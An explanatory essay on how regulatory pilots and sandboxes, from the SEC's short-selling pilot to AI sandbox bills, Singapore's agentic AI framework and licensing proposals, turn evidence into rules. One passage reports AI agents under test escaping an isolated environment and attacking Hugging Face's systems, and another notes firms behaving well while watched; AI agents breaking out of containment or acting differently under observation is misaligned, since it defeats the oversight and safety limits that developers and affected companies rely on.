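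A longer pilot probably wouldn't have included a severe market fall. If such falls come about once every ten years, a six-month study has only a 5% chance of including one. Even the 26 months from the start of the pilot to the repeal had about a 20% chance.

The SEC's economists also warned that traders might behave differently once the change was permanent and covered every stock. Would-be manipulators, they added, might have been on "good behavior" during the pilot because they expected the SEC to be watching. An AI company that knows a regulator is reading its logs during a pilot has the same incentive to behave well.

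### The restriction returns

Share prices collapsed in 2008, and many people blamed the repeal. NECSI, a research institute, counted 45 falls of more than 40% in the 12 months to October 2008. No earlier 12-month period since 1999 had more than 27. NECSI concluded that the repeal was a major contributor to the crisis, if not its outright cause. But the count can't separate the effect of the repeal from that of the collapse in mortgage lending at the same time. Prices also fell steeply in countries that had kept their restrictions.

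On February 24, 2010, the SEC voted 3–2 for a new restriction on short selling (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Votes 3-2 to Adopt Alternative Uptick Rule*, 2010). Once a stock has fallen by 10% from the previous day's close, short sellers can sell it only above the best price buyers are offering, for the rest of that day and the next. This is close to what the trader had suggested in 2007.

The SEC said it knew of no specific evidence that the repeal had made markets more volatile. Its *Amendments to Regulation SHO* lists investor confidence, which the pilot hadn't measured, among the reasons for the new rule. It also describes 2004 to 2006 as a period of low volatility. On an average day in those years, the new rule would have applied to about 1.3% of stocks, compared with about 4% from April 2001 to September 2009.

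The two dissenting commissioners complained that the staff had compared the new rule with other possible restrictions instead of with no restriction. One added that the rule could damage confidence if prices fell despite it, according to WilmerHale's *The Return of a Short Sale Price Test* (2010).

Many commenters wanted the SEC to pilot the new rule too. The SEC refused, partly because brokers would have to spend as much on new systems for a pilot as for a permanent rule. That is a weak objection if the SEC was going to impose the cost anyway. The SEC also argued that investors wouldn't gain confidence from a rule they knew was temporary. That may be true, but it would make the rule's main benefit, investor confidence, almost impossible to test in advance.

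The pilot had shown that removing the restriction did little damage in calm markets, and nothing in the 2008 crisis contradicted that. If the SEC made a mistake, it was applying the result to all conditions without an automatic safeguard for a crash.

### Effects on the stocks outside the pilot

*Potential Pilot Problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2019) later found a subtler problem with the comparison by studying how aggressively short sellers traded. An aggressive short seller sells immediately, giving up some of the small margin that a patient one earns by waiting for buyers.

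After the pilot began, short sellers gave up about 1.9 more basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the pilot stocks and about 1.6 fewer in the comparison stocks, whose rules hadn't changed. Subtracting one change from the other, as is usual, gives an effect of 3.5 basis points, nearly twice the change in the pilot stocks. Boehmer and colleagues suspect that aggressive short sellers had moved from the comparison stocks, which were still restricted, to the unrestricted pilot stocks.

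When the SEC lifted the restriction for all stocks in 2007, the spillover went the other way. Short sellers became more aggressive even in the pilot stocks, which had been free of the restriction for two years. One likely reason is that traders could now quickly short a whole list of stocks, such as an index, which had been difficult while two thirds of the list was restricted. Depending on company size, this spillover made up 20% to 34% of the total effect, and the usual comparison would have missed it.

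Boehmer and colleagues can't be certain of either explanation because other things also changed in those weeks. They find that the full repeal made trading slightly more expensive, but they don't find that it badly damaged the market. They still consider randomised pilots the cleanest way to evaluate a rule change.

AI agents that compete for the same things could easily cause similar spillovers. Suppose a ticket seller lets 5% of its customers use agents, and those customers get better seats because the agents are faster. Some of those seats would otherwise have gone to the other 95%. The pilot would show a benefit that mostly disappears once everyone has an agent.

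Even a good pilot may not be the best way to study a rule. The *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies*, a summary of the Financial Economists Roundtable's *Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2020), says that regulators can often learn enough from existing data or established economic theory, and that regulators and companies sometimes call for pilots with little scientific value. For example, a regulator can use a pilot to appear active while postponing an unpopular decision. The full paper lists Chester Spatt, the SEC's chief economist during the short-selling pilot, as one of its contacts.

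This advice is harder to follow with AI. The SEC had decades of trading records to study, while nobody had records of an AI system renewing prescriptions by itself before Utah allowed it.

### What studies of sandboxes have measured

A regulatory sandbox usually tests companies' products rather than a rule, so its results are harder to turn into law. The most studied sandbox is the one the UK's FCA opened for financial companies in 2016. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. The companies were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

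Companies entered the sandbox in batches, so the researchers could compare those already in it with those that hadn't yet joined. This is much better than comparing them with companies that never applied, but it doesn't fully remove selection bias, because a company may apply just when it is about to grow.

But capital, survival and patents are benefits to companies. A lender that charges unfair fees could do well on all three. To learn how sandboxes affect consumers, a study would have to compare complaints, losses and compensation per customer at sandbox companies with those at similar companies outside. Such studies are rare, partly because the tests are small and serious harm is uncommon.

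Critics' two main complaints are that sandboxes favour the companies they admit and that admission looks like approval. Admitted companies get a regulator's advice and sometimes relief from rules that their competitors still have to obey. Brown and Piroska (2022) call the second problem "riskwashing", meaning a regulator makes a risky product look safe by associating with it. The funding results give this complaint some support. Cornelli and colleagues think that investors put in more money partly because the sandbox reduced their uncertainty about a company. If admission reassures professional investors, it may also reassure customers, who are less able to check whether the product deserves their trust.

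Defenders answer that small companies need the help most, because large banks already employ lawyers who understand the rules. New competitors can also lower prices for everyone. They add that a company will probably test its product somewhere, and that customers are safer if a regulator is watching and has required safeguards. This last argument is good where the company could legally have launched anyway, but weaker where the sandbox waives a rule, because the test wouldn't have happened without the waiver.

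A regulator could answer much of the criticism by publishing what it learns about the rules and offering any successful waiver to every company that meets the same conditions. The admitted companies would then have only a temporary advantage.

### Sandboxes in other states and in Congress

Most recent US proposals on AI copy the structure of earlier pilots without relying on their results. A 2025 Texas law created a sandbox, in effect since January 1, 2026, where companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences. Delaware's legislature told the state's AI commission in 2025 to design a sandbox for AI agents. Utah published its first figures on AI prescribing in May 2026, too late to influence either decision.

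Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) on September 10, 2025. The bill would let AI developers apply for waivers of federal regulations so they could "test, experiment with, or temporarily" offer their products (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*). The White House's science office would run the program.

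According to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, a waiver could last up to ten years in total, and the program would end 12 years after it started. That is much longer than other pilots, which last at most one year for the EU's tests outside a sandbox and about three years for Utah's agreements. By the tenth year, the system in use would probably have little in common with the one that received the waiver.

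Cruz presented the bill as a way to simplify regulation "while preserving accountability" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, describes it as both a tool for policy experiments and part of a wider movement to remove constraints on AI. Those two aims can conflict, because an experiment must be able to show that a constraint was useful.

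The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*, which supports Cruz's bill, points to sandboxes in finance, insurance and health, as well as Utah's program and the EU's plans. The spread of sandboxes shows that governments like them, but not whether they work. The last action listed for the bill is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

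### Senator Warner's bill on AI agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. It covers agents that deal with large online platforms for their users, for example by shopping or changing account settings. Users could designate one or more of these "custodial user agents", which would have to act in the users' best interests (DLA Piper, 2026).

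According to CyberScoop, the June draft would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) certify independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents. Each agent would be linked to the identity of the person behind it, and users would have a clear way to give and withdraw permission. The FTC could remove rule-breaking companies from its list, but it couldn't stop platforms from dealing with agents that don't meet the standards.

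Permission that the user can withdraw is a form of bounded authority, like the payment mandates and India's reserved payments. But the bill seems to come mainly from a competition proposal that Warner first introduced in 2019, which would have let people appoint a trusted service to manage their social media accounts. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, similarly sees independent agents as a possible check on the platforms' power.

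When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an accident instead of a pilot. That day OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the evaluation group METR, about 700 agents carried out the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The incident is strong evidence that agents can get past their limits, but much weaker evidence about whether this bill would help, because the agents were part of a laboratory's test and weren't shopping on anyone's behalf.

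Results from live payment pilots would be more relevant. If few users withdraw an agent's permission even after the agent makes mistakes, a right to withdraw permission won't protect them much. Like the SANDBOX Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### Singapore's case studies

Singapore has chosen guidance over legislation. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive framework of its kind. The framework begins with assessing and limiting an agent's risks, and it holds humans ultimately accountable for what agents do.

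The authority asked organisations for feedback and case studies, and on May 20 it published an updated version of the guidance that included some of them. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), these cover issues such as systems with several agents, agents supplied by other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated decisions too much. The guidance therefore draws on real use more directly than either US bill does.

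According to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the case studies are meant to help other organisations by showing how their counterparts applied the recommendations. These examples are useful to a company designing its first approval step, but they don't establish that the approval steps prevented any errors. An organisation whose agent caused an embarrassing loss is also unlikely to volunteer the story. The authority could ask each contributor to describe at least one failure and report how often people had to step in.

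Guidance is easy to correct. Singapore revised its framework after four months, while the SEC took almost three years to replace the restriction it had repealed.

### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for narrow tasks. A language model can attempt almost any medical task, so it is a poor fit for device regulation. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing language models more the way states license clinicians.

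Under the proposal, as Penn LDI summarises it, a system could start with a restricted licence and work under supervision. If it performed badly, the regulator could demand changes or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would list the models the regulator had taken action against and the plans for correcting them. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable under a restricted licence, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

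This resembles a staged pilot, but Bressman and colleagues take the idea from medical careers, not from AI trial results. Their article came out in November 2025, before Utah's prescribing pilot was public. When Bressman later wrote about Utah, he called its approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

The comparison with doctors has limits, because a company can replace its model overnight after the model passes an exam. A fault in a model can also affect every patient who uses it, while a doctor's bad habit affects one practice. On the other hand, suspending one licence would stop every copy of a faulty model at once.

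An editorial published with the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a "clever thought experiment" and raises questions about who would be responsible for a licensed system and whether regulators have enough expertise. In a later article, Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter endorsed licensing, especially for systems that plan and act without supervision. The licensing plan remains an academic proposal.

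Licensing can also loosen control. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts laws for states to adopt, published its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* in January 2026. The bill argues that telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all advanced through supervised practice, and that AI can do the same. This argument also rests on an analogy rather than trial results.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from August, would create a licensing board of technologists and clinicians. Any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market would need a two-thirds majority. On a nine-member board, four members could block a new restriction however bad the latest results were. The institute also offers a version without a board. A state that wants to learn from pilots should make it at least as easy to tighten a rule as to relax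 it.

California rewrote its driverless car regulations in response to specific failures on the road, and this rewrite is still the clearest example of live experience changing the rules for an AI system.

### Where evidence goes astray on its way into law

Regulators often start a trial without deciding what result would count as success. The SEC did better than most by naming in advance what it would measure and which decisions might follow, including keeping the restriction. But its stated aims didn't specify how large an effect would justify keeping it, so people could still argue about whether the extra volatility at small companies mattered. Utah's contract with Nolla Health is more precise because it sets a pass mark in advance.

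The people who run a trial also tend to evaluate it, even when they have a stake in its success. The SEC's own economists evaluated its pilot, but outsiders could use the public trading data to prove them wrong. Medical conversations are too private to publish, but a state could give independent researchers secure access to them and let the researchers publish their findings without the company's approval.

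Temporary arrangements can also last for years because nobody decides to end them. In 1994 the SEC approved a separate short-selling restriction for Nasdaq stocks as a temporary rule and, by its own account, renewed it every year until the 2007 repeal. The pilot also ran well past its planned 12 months, but the regulation behind it had a fixed expiry date of August 6, 2007, and the repeal took effect about a month earlier. An expiry date works best when the old rule returns automatically, as in Utah, because the company then has to justify continuing.

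Failures are the results most likely to go unpublished, because a company that abandons a trial has little reason to explain why. The next company may then repeat its mistake. California's new reporting rules stop driverless car companies from reporting only their successes. Regulators of other AI systems could require a report on every abandoned pilot and publish it after removing personal details. They would need to impose this requirement before the trial begins, while the company still wants permission to start.
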